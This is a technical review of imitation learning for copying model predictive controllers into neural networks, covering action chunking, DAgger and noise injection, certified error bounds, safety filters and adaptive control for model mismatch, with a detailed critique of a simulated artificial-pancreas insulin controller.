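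Take a plant $y(t+1)=0.8\,y(t)+v(t)$, which is stable without control, and a learner with the wrong sign, $v=0.3y$. With feedback at every step, the state grows by 10% per step. Now let the learner output a sequence in which each action is half the previous one: $0.3y$, $0.15y$, $0.075y$ and so on. After $\ell$ steps without feedback, a starting state $y$ has become

$$\big(2\times0.8^{\ell}-0.5^{\ell}\big)\,y .$$

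Each chunk multiplies the state by 1.1 if it is one step long, 1.03 for two steps, 0.90 for three and 0.62 for five. With chunks of three or more steps, the state shrinks from one chunk to the next even though the learner's response is still wrong, because the plant's own damping has time to outweigh the mistake before the learner reacts again.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works generally on plants that are incrementally stable without control. The trajectory error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, with no factor of $T$. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the plant's and the learner's constants. One condition is that the predicted actions form a consistent plan, meaning that a stable closed loop would produce them on some model of the plant, even an inaccurate one. In the example, the halving sequence fits a model in which the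 state halves at each step.

The learner has to execute the whole chunk, because the exponential lower bound still applies if it predicts a long sequence but replans after every action. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool with a robot arm, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer sequences mattered less. The network set the target position of the arm's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm there. This inner controller makes the system that the network controls stable.

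Chunking removes the feedback that stabilises an unstable plant. In the plant $y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)$, a disturbance of 0.01 at the start of a ten-step chunk grows to about 0.05 before the learner can respond. With the teacher's feedback at every step, it would shrink to about 0.00002 in the same time. Chunking badly damaged performance on HalfCheetah, which has no stabilising inner controller.

### Whether the teacher has to be queried again

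Zhang and colleagues conclude that a near-optimal copy does not in theory require repeated, adaptive queries, but they leave measuring how much such queries add in practice to future work. A robotics experiment by Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, reported in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026), seems at first to cast doubt on noise injection. They wanted to know why robot policies often work better when they execute long chunks of actions. If chunks help mainly by limiting drift, other remedies for drift should make them less necessary.

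Their main finding suggests a different cause, which is that people pause, hesitate and follow plans the learner can't observe. In four simulated tasks, learners trained on human demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length. When the teacher was a program or trained policy whose action depended only on what the learner could also see, learners did best by replanning at every step, or nearly so. A learner that sees only the last two images can't tell whether a pause has lasted one step or ten, so it may pause forever. Either a long chunk or a longer history of images can get it past the pause.

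Zeng and colleagues then tried three remedies for drift on a simulated furniture-assembly task. With 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden plans, chunks of four actions worked best, so drift did matter when data were scarce. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 favoured shorter chunks only slightly, and three rounds of HG-DAgger also had little effect on the best chunk length. They also injected noise, varying its strength and the share of clean runs. Moderate settings raised the success rate for single actions and for chunks of eight or more, but the best length did not shift clearly or systematically towards shorter chunks.

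They warn that the noise experiment is not a clean test, for several reasons:

- The teacher was a program with hidden memory, whereas Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes a deterministic teacher without memory.
- Noise can push the robot back to an earlier stage of the task while the program's memory stays at the later one. Similar states then receive different labels, which may favour long chunks.
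- In a recorded chunk, the later actions respond to noise that the learner will not encounter when it carries out the chunk. This mismatch hurts long chunks most and so favours short ones.

The experiment also tested whether noise reduces the need for long chunks. That is a different question from whether noise can replace queries, so the experiment does little to undermine the theorem. Its main finding is encouraging for anyone copying an MPC. An MPC that receives the full state and always starts its solver from the same guess has no hidden memory, so its copy should be able to use feedback at every step.

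The figure-of-eight flights provide more direct evidence about querying the teacher, because the teacher was an MPC. Without extra data, DAgger raised the success rate in wind from 0% to 97.6%. With states from the whole tube, cloning alone reached 99.9%. Querying still helped slightly when there were few samples per step. With 18 samples and two or ten demonstrations, cloning succeeded in 97% of windy flights and DAgger in all of them. With 25 or more samples, both succeeded every time.

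Perturbed data can therefore replace most queries to the teacher when the teacher varies smoothly, the network is large enough to copy it, and the engineer can predict how far the system will stray. Each of these conditions can fail when the teacher is an MPC. A network too small to copy the teacher may settle into states well outside the range the engineer chose to perturb over, and the engineer can find those states only by running the learner.

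With a good simulator, an engineer can combine perturbation with DAgger. Tube samples or noisy runs, collected in one parallel round, can train a reasonable first network. Starting from that network avoids the erratic early runs that spoil some of DAgger's data. A few rounds of DAgger can then add labels wherever the network still drifts. On real hardware, perturbing the teacher is the safer first choice, as long as the disturbances leave the system enough room to recover.

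## Guarantees for the copied controller in operation

Better data reduce copying errors but don't eliminate them. To keep the MPC's guarantees, an engineer has to know how large an error the system can tolerate, then show that the network stays within that limit. If nobody can show this in advance, the device can check each action before carrying it out. Both approaches depend on a model of the plant, so they need separate protection against differences between the model and the real plant.

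### A teacher that tolerates copying errors

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, build the tolerance into the teacher. Like Ahn and colleagues' robust MPC for linear systems, theirs treats the copying error as a disturbance, and it keeps its guarantees as long as no action is wrong by more than a chosen amount $\eta$. The argument for nonlinear systems has five steps:

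1. An action error of at most $\eta$ changes the next state by at most $\lambda\eta$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the plant responds to its input.
2. Some feedback law can make nearby trajectories draw together by a fixed factor per step. The effects of past errors then form a geometric series with a finite sum.
3. The MPC tightens its constraints by a margin that grows along the plan in line with this sum. Its terminal set has enough slack to absorb the error left at the end.
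4. A feasible plan at one step therefore leaves a feasible plan at the next, whatever the error was. The system keeps to its original constraints and converges to a small region around the target.
5. This holds for any controller whose actions stay within $\eta$ of the MPC's, including the network.

Step 2 makes a large difference. Suppose the scalar plant $y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)$ has action errors of up to 0.1 and a state limit of 1. If the designer ignores feedback, the effect of each error grows by 20% per step. The total could reach 1.3 after seven steps, which exceeds the state limit, so no plan that long is safe. With the teacher's feedback, the total stays inside the tube of ±0.2 described earlier, so the MPC can plan within ±0.8 over any horizon. In Hertneck and colleagues' example, an older method that ignored feedback would have tolerated an error of at most $10^{-41}$.

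That example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and an unstable operating point. The MPC plans 180 steps of 0.1 seconds and tolerates an error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. This tolerance requires state limits that are about 27% tighter by the end of the plan. The network was trained on 1.6 million labels on a grid. It computes an action in 3 ms, whereas the MPC takes 0.71 seconds on average, much longer than the control interval.

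### How many test runs are enough

The largest error can be high even when the average error is low, so Hertneck and colleagues test whole runs. Each run starts in a random feasible state and ends in the terminal set, where a simple controller with known guarantees can take over. A run passes if the network's action stays within $\eta$ of the MPC's in every state of the run.

They turn the observed pass rate into a lower limit on the true one with Hoeffding's inequality. In its one-sided form, the chance that the observed rate in $p$ independent runs exceeds the true rate by $e$ or more is at most $\exp(-2pe^2)$. Suppose every run passes, and the engineer wants to show with 99% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%. This requires

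$$p\ge\frac{\ln 100}{2\times0.01^2}\approx 23{,}000 .$$

An exact binomial calculation requires far fewer runs. If the true rate were below 99%, the chance of $p$ passes in a row would be below $0.99^p$, which falls below 1% at $p=459$. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 662. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much higher figure because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% pass rate would produce, and results near 100% vary much less.

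In the reactor test, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed, so about 45 failed. The two-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a lower bound on the pass rate that is 0.87 percentage points below this, almost exactly the 99% target. An exact binomial calculation on the same counts gives a lower bound of about 99.8%.

The choice of formula matters because the MPC problem must be solved at every state in a test run for comparison. If each run has 100 steps and each solve takes 0.1 seconds, 459 runs take 77 minutes on one processor and 23,000 take 64 hours. The whole design procedure for the reactor took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

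A pass rate of 99% applies only to starting states drawn as they were in the test, which for the reactor meant uniformly from the feasible set. If a device usually starts in a corner that makes up 1% of that set, every run from there could fail without contradicting the result. The rate is per run, so 1,000 runs could include ten failures. Some of these may be harmless, since an error slightly above $\eta$ need not break a constraint. The test uses the designer's model, so it provides no evidence about a plant with different parameters.

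Repeated testing also weakens the confidence. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds runs until the test succeeds or the number of runs reaches a maximum. If it reaches the maximum, the procedure retrains the network and tests again. Each attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck. An engineer who plans up to ten attempts could allow each one a 0.1% chance of a false pass instead of 1%, which raises the number of clean runs required from 459 to 688.

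### A bound for every state

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the random test with a bound that holds across the whole operating region. Suppose the network's error is at most $\varepsilon_D$ in every labelled state. Between a labelled state $x^*$ and another state $x$, the MPC's action changes by at most $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ times the distance, and the network's by at most $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$ times the distance. Hence

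$$\|\pi_\theta(x)-\pi^\star(x)\|\le\varepsilon_D+(L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}})\,\|x-x^*\| .$$

If the robust MPC tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$, every state must therefore have a labelled state within a distance of

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_D}{L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}}} .$$

The engineer sets these numbers in advance, labels enough states to cover the region, and trains the network while keeping its weights small enough to stay within $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$.

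The main example is a simulated reactor with four concentrations as its state. The MPC tolerates an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. With $\varepsilon_D=0.01$ and slope limits of 3.15 and 3.5, $\delta$ is 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million labels. Computing them at 20.73 ms per solve takes about 37 hours. The network computes an action in 0.59 ms, but the reactor needs a new one only every 30 seconds, so the exact MPC would have been fast enough.

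In 100 test runs of 160 steps, the network broke no constraint, and its largest error was 0.00086. By the binomial calculation, 100 clean runs from random starts would support a pass rate of only about 95.5% with 99% confidence. The coverage bound also applies to states that no test run visited, and it doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs. But it needs a lot of data. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the number of labels by 16 with four state variables and by 1,024 with ten. The bound was also very loose here, with a certified error 58 times the largest one observed.

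The weakest part of the guarantee is the estimate of $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$, which Alsmeier and colleagues computed from finite differences at 10,000 points. The policy may be steeper between them. Their theorem also requires the nearby labelled state to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as $x$, which even spacing doesn't ensure. A kink in the policy should do little harm, because the slopes on both sides stay within the limit, but a jump would break the bound. This can happen in front of an obstacle, where two states 0.006 apart can have opposite steering labels.

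The robust MPC also does not account for feedback when it adds up future errors, so its margins grow quickly. In a second example, a drone that moves only vertically, the margins for planning 30 steps ahead took up about 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the speed range.

### Bounding the cost of the plan

An action far from the teacher's can be just as good, for instance when the MPC has two equally good answers. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, therefore bound the cost of the network's plan instead of its distance from the teacher's actions. The network outputs a whole sequence of actions, and a correction procedure adjusts it to satisfy the constraints. Let $V(x)$ be the optimal cost from state $x$, with the target at zero, and suppose the corrected plan costs at most $\alpha\|x\|^2+\beta$ more.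 If each step costs at least $q\|x\|^2$, then the next state $x^+$ satisfies

$$V(x^+)\le V(x)-(q-\alpha)\|x\|^2+\beta .$$

Completing one step of the plan removes at least $q\|x\|^2$ from the remaining cost, while the plan's imperfection adds at most $\alpha\|x\|^2+\beta$. If $\alpha<q$, the optimal cost falls whenever $\|x\|^2$ exceeds $\beta/(q-\alpha)$. The state then approaches the target to within a distance that depends on $\beta$, and converges to it if $\beta=0$.

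The bound is hard to verify over a whole region. Wang and colleagues use sampled states to fit an upper limit on the network's cost. They obtain a lower limit on the optimal cost from a simplified convex problem, and divide the region further wherever the two limits are too far apart. With two state variables, 838 samples per region are enough to show with 99% confidence that the result holds for 99% of states drawn the same way.

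They point out that a bound that holds in 99% of the region does not prove stability, because the argument needs it to hold in every state. A run that starts where the bound holds can move into the remaining 1%. If each step independently had a 1% chance of landing there, 63% of 100-step runs would do so at least once. Distribution drift makes this worse, since the network's own errors may lead the system to those states. Hertneck and colleagues' test avoids this problem by sampling complete runs under the network's control.

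### Checking each plan before using it

A device can also do without any bound on the copying error. In Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, the network again outputs a whole plan, and the processor decides at every step whether to use it:

1. The network computes a new plan from the current state.
2. The processor simulates the plan on the model and checks every constraint, including the terminal set.
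3. It compares the plan with a backup, which consists of the unused part of the last accepted plan plus one action from the terminal controller.
4. If the new plan is feasible and costs no more than the backup, the device carries out its first action. Otherwise it carries out the first action of the backup.

With an exact model, the backup is always feasible, for the same reason that a well-designed MPC stays feasible. Its cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken. The device never accepts a plan with a higher cost, so the cost keeps falling and the system converges to the target. A poor network can make control less efficient but not unsafe. The device needs an initial feasible plan, which is easy to supply if it starts at rest.

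Hose and colleagues simulated a reactor similar to Hertneck and colleagues' and a quadcopter flying near a wall.

| Measure | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Time for network and check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time for the full optimisation | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the backup | 48.8% | 8.16% |

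The solver started without a good initial guess, so the speedup in the table is probably too large. But even one solver iteration took 0.7 ms for the reactor and 2.4 ms for the quadcopter, about ten times as long as the network and the check together.

For the reactor, the controller used the backup at almost half of all steps, but rarely because the network's plan was unsafe. The network's plan scored worse than the backup on the control objective in 99.9% of these cases and broke a state constraint in only 0.2%. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the rejected plans broke a state constraint. In one run, the network alone flew the quadcopter into the wall, while with the check, three backup steps were enough to avoid it.

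The check is only as accurate as the model it simulates, and Hose and colleagues leave model mismatch to future work. A backup that is a fixed list of actions has no feedback, so disturbances grow on an unstable plant, as they do during a long action chunk. Planning a feedback term along with the actions reduces this risk.

### Changing an unsafe action as little as possible

A safety filter takes the action proposed by any controller and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest safe one. A predictive safety filter considers plans that meet all constraints and end in a safe terminal set, and picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.

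The filter protects the system without steering it towards the target. With actions limited to between −1 and 1, the safe states of the scalar plant are those between −5 and 5. At $y=4.8$, a faulty learner outputs zero, which would take the state to 5.76. The filter changes the action to −0.76, which takes the state to 5 instead. It must then apply −1 at every step to keep the state there, and any outward disturbance, however small, makes recovery impossible. The cost test in Hose and colleagues' method prevents this kind of stalling.

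A predictive filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which brings back the original difficulty with computing time. Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, speed up a filter that can also bring a system back from outside its constraints. The original filter first computes $h(x)$, the smallest total constraint violation of any plan from state $x$, which is zero in the safe set. It then solves a second problem to find the action closest to the controller's that allows a plan with this smallest violation. Didier and colleagues instead train a network to predict $h$, and look for the closest action that lowers the prediction by a required amount. For their simulated car, the search involves two numbers instead of the 100 in a 50-step plan.

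The car needs a new command every 50 ms. The original filter took 176.5 ms on average. The approximate one took about 5 ms in a version that always has a solution, and 3.0–3.5 ms in a simpler version that may not have one. In tests, the car started outside its lane under a deliberately destabilising controller, and all the filters brought it back.

The approximate filter's guarantee is weaker than the original's. If the network's prediction of $h$ is wrong by at most $e$, the true value can fall by up to $4e$ less than intended. Estimating the largest possible decrease adds an error of up to $2e$, because it uses predictions for both the current and the next state, and applying the result adds up to another $2e$. The violation may therefore stop shrinking close to the safe set, where the intended decrease is small. The designer can tighten the constraints so that the system still ends up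 within the real limits, but this again requires a reliable bound on a network's error. Didier and colleagues suggest estimating this bound by sampling, as Hertneck and colleagues do.

### When the real plant differs from the model

A robust MPC can reserve part of its margin for small errors in the copied controller. In Alsmeier and colleagues' reactor example, the design allows copying errors to shift the next state by up to 0.0025 and reserves another 0.001 for other disturbances. This works if the copying error stays within its allowance, but a larger allowance leaves the MPC less room to plan.

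Beyond that, a better copy doesn't help. Suppose the real scalar plant has a constant push that the model lacks:

$$y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)+0.2 .$$

The teacher, $v=-0.7y$, settles at $y=0.4$ instead of zero, and so does a perfect copy of it. An adaptive controller can remove this offset by comparing the measured state with the model's prediction. The measured state is always 0.2 higher, so the controller subtracts 0.2 from later actions.

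Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, combine an adaptive layer with Taylor series imitation, which also matches the teacher's derivatives. Let $X_t$ be the real state under the combined controller, $x'_t$ the model's state under the learner alone, and $x^\star_t$ the model's state under the teacher. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathbb E\|X_t-x^\star_t\|\le\mathbb E\|x'_t-x^\star_t\|+\mathbb E\|X_t-x'_t\| .$$

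The first term on the right is the effect of imperfect copying. Its bound shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$. The last term is the effect of mismatch and random disturbances, and no number of demonstrations reduces its bound. The adaptive layer, called $\mathcal L_1$-DRAC (distributionally robust adaptive control), limits it in three stages:

1. A predictor runs the known model alongside the real system.
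2. An adaptation law turns the difference between the predicted and measured states into an estimate of the disturbance.
3. A low-pass filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate, and the controller subtracts the rest from the learner's action.

The adaptive layer can directly cancel only disturbances that act through the same channels as the controls. The theory also assumes that the teacher makes nearby trajectories converge, and that the designer knows how fast the model errors can grow with the state. In Gahlawat and colleagues' simulation with four state variables, the learner alone became unstable under added disturbances, but with the adaptive layer its distance from the teacher's path stayed bounded.

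### Training for the disturbances that remain

The adaptive layer doesn't remove disturbances completely, and ordinary Taylor series imitation doesn't account for what remains. The framework in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, July 2026) keeps the adaptive layer and changes how the learner trains.

Their training loss compares the learner with the teacher under the worst probability distribution of states near each recorded state $x$. "Near" means within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a single recorded state, the permitted distributions are those with a root-mean-square distance from $x$ of at most $\rho$. In practice, training can search for nearby states where the learner and teacher disagree most. The method extrapolates the teacher's action at those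 states from the recorded derivatives instead of querying the teacher. For an MPC, this extrapolation is unreliable where the active constraints change.

A further term in the loss penalises actions that bring the next state too close to a safety limit. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% risk, split equally between two limits. The worst permitted distribution then puts 2.5% of the probability at a distance $D$ in the direction of one limit and the rest at the predicted state. Its root-mean-square distance is $D\sqrt{0.025}$, which can't exceed $\rho$, so the margin must be

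$$D=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{0.025}}\approx6.3\,\rho .$$

If $\rho$ is 1 cm, the learner has to keep its predicted position 6.3 cm from the limit to avoid the penalty.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the framework on a simulated drone. The teacher was a path planner that guided the drone around a horizontal circle of radius 0.8 metres, while a separate controller stabilised the flight. The safe region ended at 0.8 metres in two directions, so the circle touched both limits. The learner trained on ten demonstrations.

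| Training | Adaptive layer | Disturbances | Flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor series imitation | No | No | Follows the circle but enters the unsafe region |
| Taylor series imitation | No | Yes | Departs from the circle and enters the unsafe region |
| Taylor series imitation | Yes | Yes | Closer to the circle but still enters the unsafe region |
| Robust loss with safety term | Yes | Yes | Follows the circle, but turns inwards near the limits |

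The adaptive layer made the drone follow its teacher more closely, but the teacher's path left no margin for error. Only the new training loss made the learner leave that path where following it was dangerous. The study doesn't separate the effect of the robust comparison from that of the safety term, and it shows flight paths without counting violations. The safety term covers only the next step, and because it is a penalty, training can trade it against accurate copying. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose $\rho$ by experiment, because the adaptive layer's actual bound depends on the trained learner, and training requires a value for $\rho$.

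## An insulin controller copied in simulation

Insulin dosing combines several difficulties that came up separately in earlier examples. The controller can't measure the patient's full state, its sensor readings lag behind blood glucose, and insulin can only lower glucose. In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to copy an MPC that doses insulin, using only simulated patients. Both this paper and its conference version, *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Bayesian Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2021), conclude that the network outperforms an MPC that has to estimate the patient's state.

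### The artificial pancreas

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which can eventually lead to blindness, kidney failure or stroke. Too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can cause unconsciousness or death.

An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin there, and an algorithm that sets the dose from the sensor's readings. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Common clinical targets are more than 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below it.

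Both the sensor and the insulin are slow. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by an estimated 5–10 minutes (*Vasodilatory effects of glucagon*). Most fast-acting insulins start to work 10–15 minutes after injection and peak after one to two hours (*A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*). The effect of a correction therefore peaks roughly 65 to 130 minutes after the change in blood glucose that prompted it.

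A meal can raise glucose much faster than that. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* explains that this is why users of most systems still announce each meal and take a dose with it. These systems are called hybrid because the algorithm automates only the rest of the dosing.

### An overdose can't be taken back

A pump can add insulin but can't remove it. Suppose each unit eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the pump normally delivers one unit an hour to keep glucose steady between meals. If the controller gives two units too few, glucose settles at 200 instead of 120, and giving two more units later corrects this. If it gives two units too many, glucose falls toward 40. The controller can then stop the pump, but withholding two units takes two hours and affects glucose with the same delay as giving them, and by then the patient may need sugar.

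In terms of the recoverability bound, an underdose is easy to correct, but an overdose is hard to correct however good the teacher that takes over. After an overdose, an MPC teacher can only set the dose to zero, which is correct but may be too late. DAgger can teach a learner to stop the pump promptly but not to undo a dose, so the learner has to avoid overdosing.

Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Chen and colleagues used insulin alone, the more established treatment. Insulin cannot raise glucose, so most insulin-only systems dose cautiously and accept somewhat higher glucose.

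### The MPC and the hidden patient

The simulated patient is a set of differential equations, published by Hovorka and colleagues in 2004, with 14 state variables that track glucose and insulin as they move through the body. The sensor reports one noisy number. At each step, the MPC chooses insulin rates $u$ to minimise

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{N_p} d_{BG}(x_{t+k})+\beta\sum_{k=0}^{N_c-1}(\Delta u_{t+k})^2 .$$

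The function $d_{BG}$ penalises deviations of predicted glucose from its target, and the second sum penalises abrupt changes in the insulin rate. The prediction horizon $N_p$ is 150 minutes. The MPC chooses insulin rates for the first $N_c=100$ minutes and assumes the patient's normal background rate after that. The only hard constraints are on the insulin rate. Glucose appears only in the cost function, so the teacher's optimisation problem remains feasible even when the patient is already hypoglycaemic.

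An MPC for a real patient would first have to estimate the 14 state variables. Chen and colleagues' comparison controller does this with moving horizon estimation, which searches for the state that best explains a window of past readings, doses and meals. The estimate can be wrong because the readings are noisy or the model doesn't fit the patient.

They give computing load and estimation errors as their two reasons for replacing this controller with a network. The computing argument looks weaker here than it did for the wrench or the pendulum, because glucose sensors typically give a reading only every five minutes. The network needed about 20 ms per dose on a workstation and was on average more than 150 times as fast as the MPC-based optimisation, which implies that the optimisation took a little over 3 seconds. Even a processor 40 times slower would finish it in a little over two minutes,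 though a small device might lack the memory or battery to run it.

The network is not small either, with about 800,000 weights, or 3.2 MB at four bytes each. It is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with three layers of 200 units. Chen and colleagues expected similar speed on embedded hardware but tested it only on the workstation. The better reason for copying the MPC is that the network can learn estimation and control together. Networks without memory performed poorly, which supports this, since the insulin still on its way into the blood is hard to estimate from a single reading.

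### The training loop

The training method adapts PLATO. Each round simulates one day of 1,440 steps, with random meals and a random starting state. The insulin doses are set by an adaptive teacher, an MPC with a penalty for departing from the network's doses. The ordinary MPC provides the training labels. Both controllers receive the true patient state. After each simulated day, the network retrains on all the data collected so far.

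At each step, the network receives the sensor reading, the previous dose and the carbohydrate the patient will eat 150 minutes later. Its memory supplies the rest of the history. It never receives the true state, which every label depends on.

The adaptive teacher in round $i$ minimises

$$J+\rho_i\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}|u_t-\hat u_j|,\qquad \rho_i=1-0.8^{\,i-1},$$

where $\hat u_1,\dots,\hat u_n$ are doses sampled from the network. In round 1 the weight $\rho_i$ is zero, which amounts to behaviour cloning, so an untrained network has no influence. The weight reaches 0.2 in round 2, 0.87 in round 10 and 0.99 in round 20.

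PLATO's Kullback–Leibler penalty is infinite or undefined when the teacher gives a single dose and the learner a handful of samples. Chen and colleagues replaced it with the average absolute difference shown above (a Wasserstein distance). The change also affects safety. Suppose a dose error of $e$ mU/min adds $0.05e^2$ to the MPC's cost, $\rho$ is 0.8, and the network's samples all agree. If the network suggests 5 mU/min more than the MPC, the adaptive teacher follows it completely. If the network suggests 40 more, the teacher moves by only 8, because each further unit would add more to the MPC's cost than it would remove from the penalty. A squared penalty with the same weight as the MPC's cost would have moved the teacher halfway in both cases, giving 20 mU/min too much in the second.

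The previous dose is a risky input because a network can learn to repeat it. Here the recorded previous dose comes from the adaptive teacher and the label comes from the ordinary MPC, so repeating the previous dose does not exactly reproduce the label. As the adaptive teacher acts more like the network, its doses also carry less information about the true state, which makes the training inputs more like those the network receives in operation.

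The full run took 34 rounds and produced 48,960 labelled steps, all from one virtual patient whose parameters never changed. Each step needed two MPC solutions at about 3 seconds each, which would take roughly 82 hours in total on one processor. The labels could be computed in parallel afterwards, but the adaptive teacher's doses must be computed in order because each one changes the next state.

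### Forty-seven possible doses

As in the battery example, a network that averages a better-informed teacher's labels can give too much. To address this, Chen and colleagues have the network produce a range of doses and choose from the lower end when glucose is low.

The range comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off neurons at random, as DropoutDAgger does. Each neuron has a 20% chance of being switched off, and 47 runs of the network give 47 doses.

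The number 47 comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let $F$ be the distribution that an unlimited number of runs would give and $F_n$ the one observed in $n$ runs. Then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_u|F_n(u)-F(u)|>0.2\Big)\le 2e^{-2n(0.2)^2},$$

which first falls below 5% at $n=47$. This is a loose guarantee. The middle of the 47 doses could lie anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the full distribution, and narrowing that to between the 45th and 55th would take 738 runs. The inequality also concerns only the network's own distribution. It gives no assurance that the right dose lies anywhere in it.

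The controller sorts the 47 doses from smallest to largest and applies number $M$. For a last sensor reading of $y$, the 2020 paper prints the rule as

$$M=n\left\lceil\frac{y-70}{180-70}\right\rceil .$$

The brackets round up to the next whole number. For any reading above 70 and up to 180, the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and rounds up to 1, so $M$ is always 47 and the patient always gets the largest dose. That contradicts the accompanying text, which describes a cautious dose near hypoglycaemia and an aggressive one near hyperglycaemia. The intended rule must be to multiply first and round afterwards:

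$$M=\left\lceil n\,\frac{y-70}{180-70}\right\rceil,$$

with $M$ kept between 1 and 47 when the reading is out of range. The table applies both versions to 47 evenly spaced doses, in mU/min.

| Reading | $M$ as printed | $M$ as intended | Intended dose, samples from 18 to 22 | Intended dose, samples from 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mg/dL | 47 | 5 | 18.3 | 11.7 |
| 125 mg/dL | 47 | 24 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
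| 170 mg/dL | 47 | 43 | 21.7 | 28.3 |

The experimental results also fit the intended version of the rule better. Compared with averaging the 47 doses, the rule raised the fixed patient's total insulin by about 2% and slightly reduced the time in hypoglycaemia. Always taking the largest dose would more likely have increased that time.

Greater uncertainty reduces the insulin dose when glucose is below the middle of the range and increases it when glucose is above. Chen and colleagues argue that the increase is safe because glucose is then well away from the danger threshold, but their argument is doubtful because insulin acts slowly. The rule depends on the glucose level but not on whether it is rising or falling. A patient at 170 and falling fast, with a large mealtime dose still taking effect, may be an hour from hypoglycaemia, yet the rule would still respond to uncertainty with extra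 insulin. A sensor that reads too high would trigger the same response.

### How badly plain cloning failed

To test the adaptive teacher, Chen and colleagues trained a second network on the same number of examples, with the ordinary MPC choosing every dose. After 20 rounds, the network trained with the adaptive teacher kept glucose in range 79.60% of the time. The network cloned from the ordinary MPC kept it in range 17.35% of the time, which leaves the patient out of range for almost 20 hours a day.

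This failure probably arose mostly because the teacher controlled glucose so well. Given the true state and the coming meals, the MPC kept the fixed patient's glucose between about 123 and 181 mg/dL on an average day, so its runs contained almost no examples of low glucose and few of high glucose. A cloned network that let glucose drift to 90 or 230 mg/dL had not been trained on those levels. Its training error was still the lower of the two at first, so a good fit to the demonstrations again did not predict good control.

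This is strong evidence against cloning a near-perfect insulin controller from undisturbed runs, but weaker evidence for the adaptive teacher in particular, because the comparison included neither DAgger nor noise injection. Letting the learner act, as DAgger does, would have posed no safety risk because the patients were simulated.

### Better than the MPC with an estimator

The main test compared five controllers after all 34 rounds, each on 90 simulated days. The fixed patient is the one from training. The varying patient's parameters change during the day, and in the cohort they also differ between patients. Each cell gives the percentage of time in range, then the percentage of time in hypoglycaemia.

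| Controller | Fixed patient | Varying patient | Patient cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, true state | 99.84 / 0.00 | 99.80 / 0.00 | 99.15 / 0.00 |
| MPC, estimated state | 80.40 / 0.92 | 79.88 / 1.44 | 77.17 / 0.85 |
| Network, dropout off | 85.40 / 0.21 | 82.66 / 0.53 | 82.63 / 0.45 |
| Network, average of 47 doses | 86.33 / 0.23 | 86.34 / 0.33 | 85.45 / 0.32 |
| Network, dose chosen by reading | 91.73 / 0.13 | 91.73 / 0.05 | 85.57 / 0.04 |

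For the fixed patient, the best network kept glucose in range for 2.7 more hours a day than the MPC with an estimator did. About half of that gain came from choosing the dose according to the reading. In the cohort, this rule made no significant difference to time in range.

The fixed-patient result doesn't support Chen and colleagues' general conclusion that a network trained this way is preferable to explicit state estimation. In that test, the estimator had the exact patient model and the same kinds of information as the network (past readings, doses and meals). An ideal controller using that information would do at least as well as any network. The 11-point gap is therefore due to the weakness of this particular estimator and of an MPC that treats its estimates as exact. A better filter, or an MPC that plans for several plausible states, might narrow the gap.

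The teacher scored 99.84% using the true state of the body, which no sensor provides, so its score is not a realistic target for the network either. Because the study has no benchmark for the best control possible from sensor readings, it is unclear how much of the remaining eight points comes from missing information and how much from imperfect copying.

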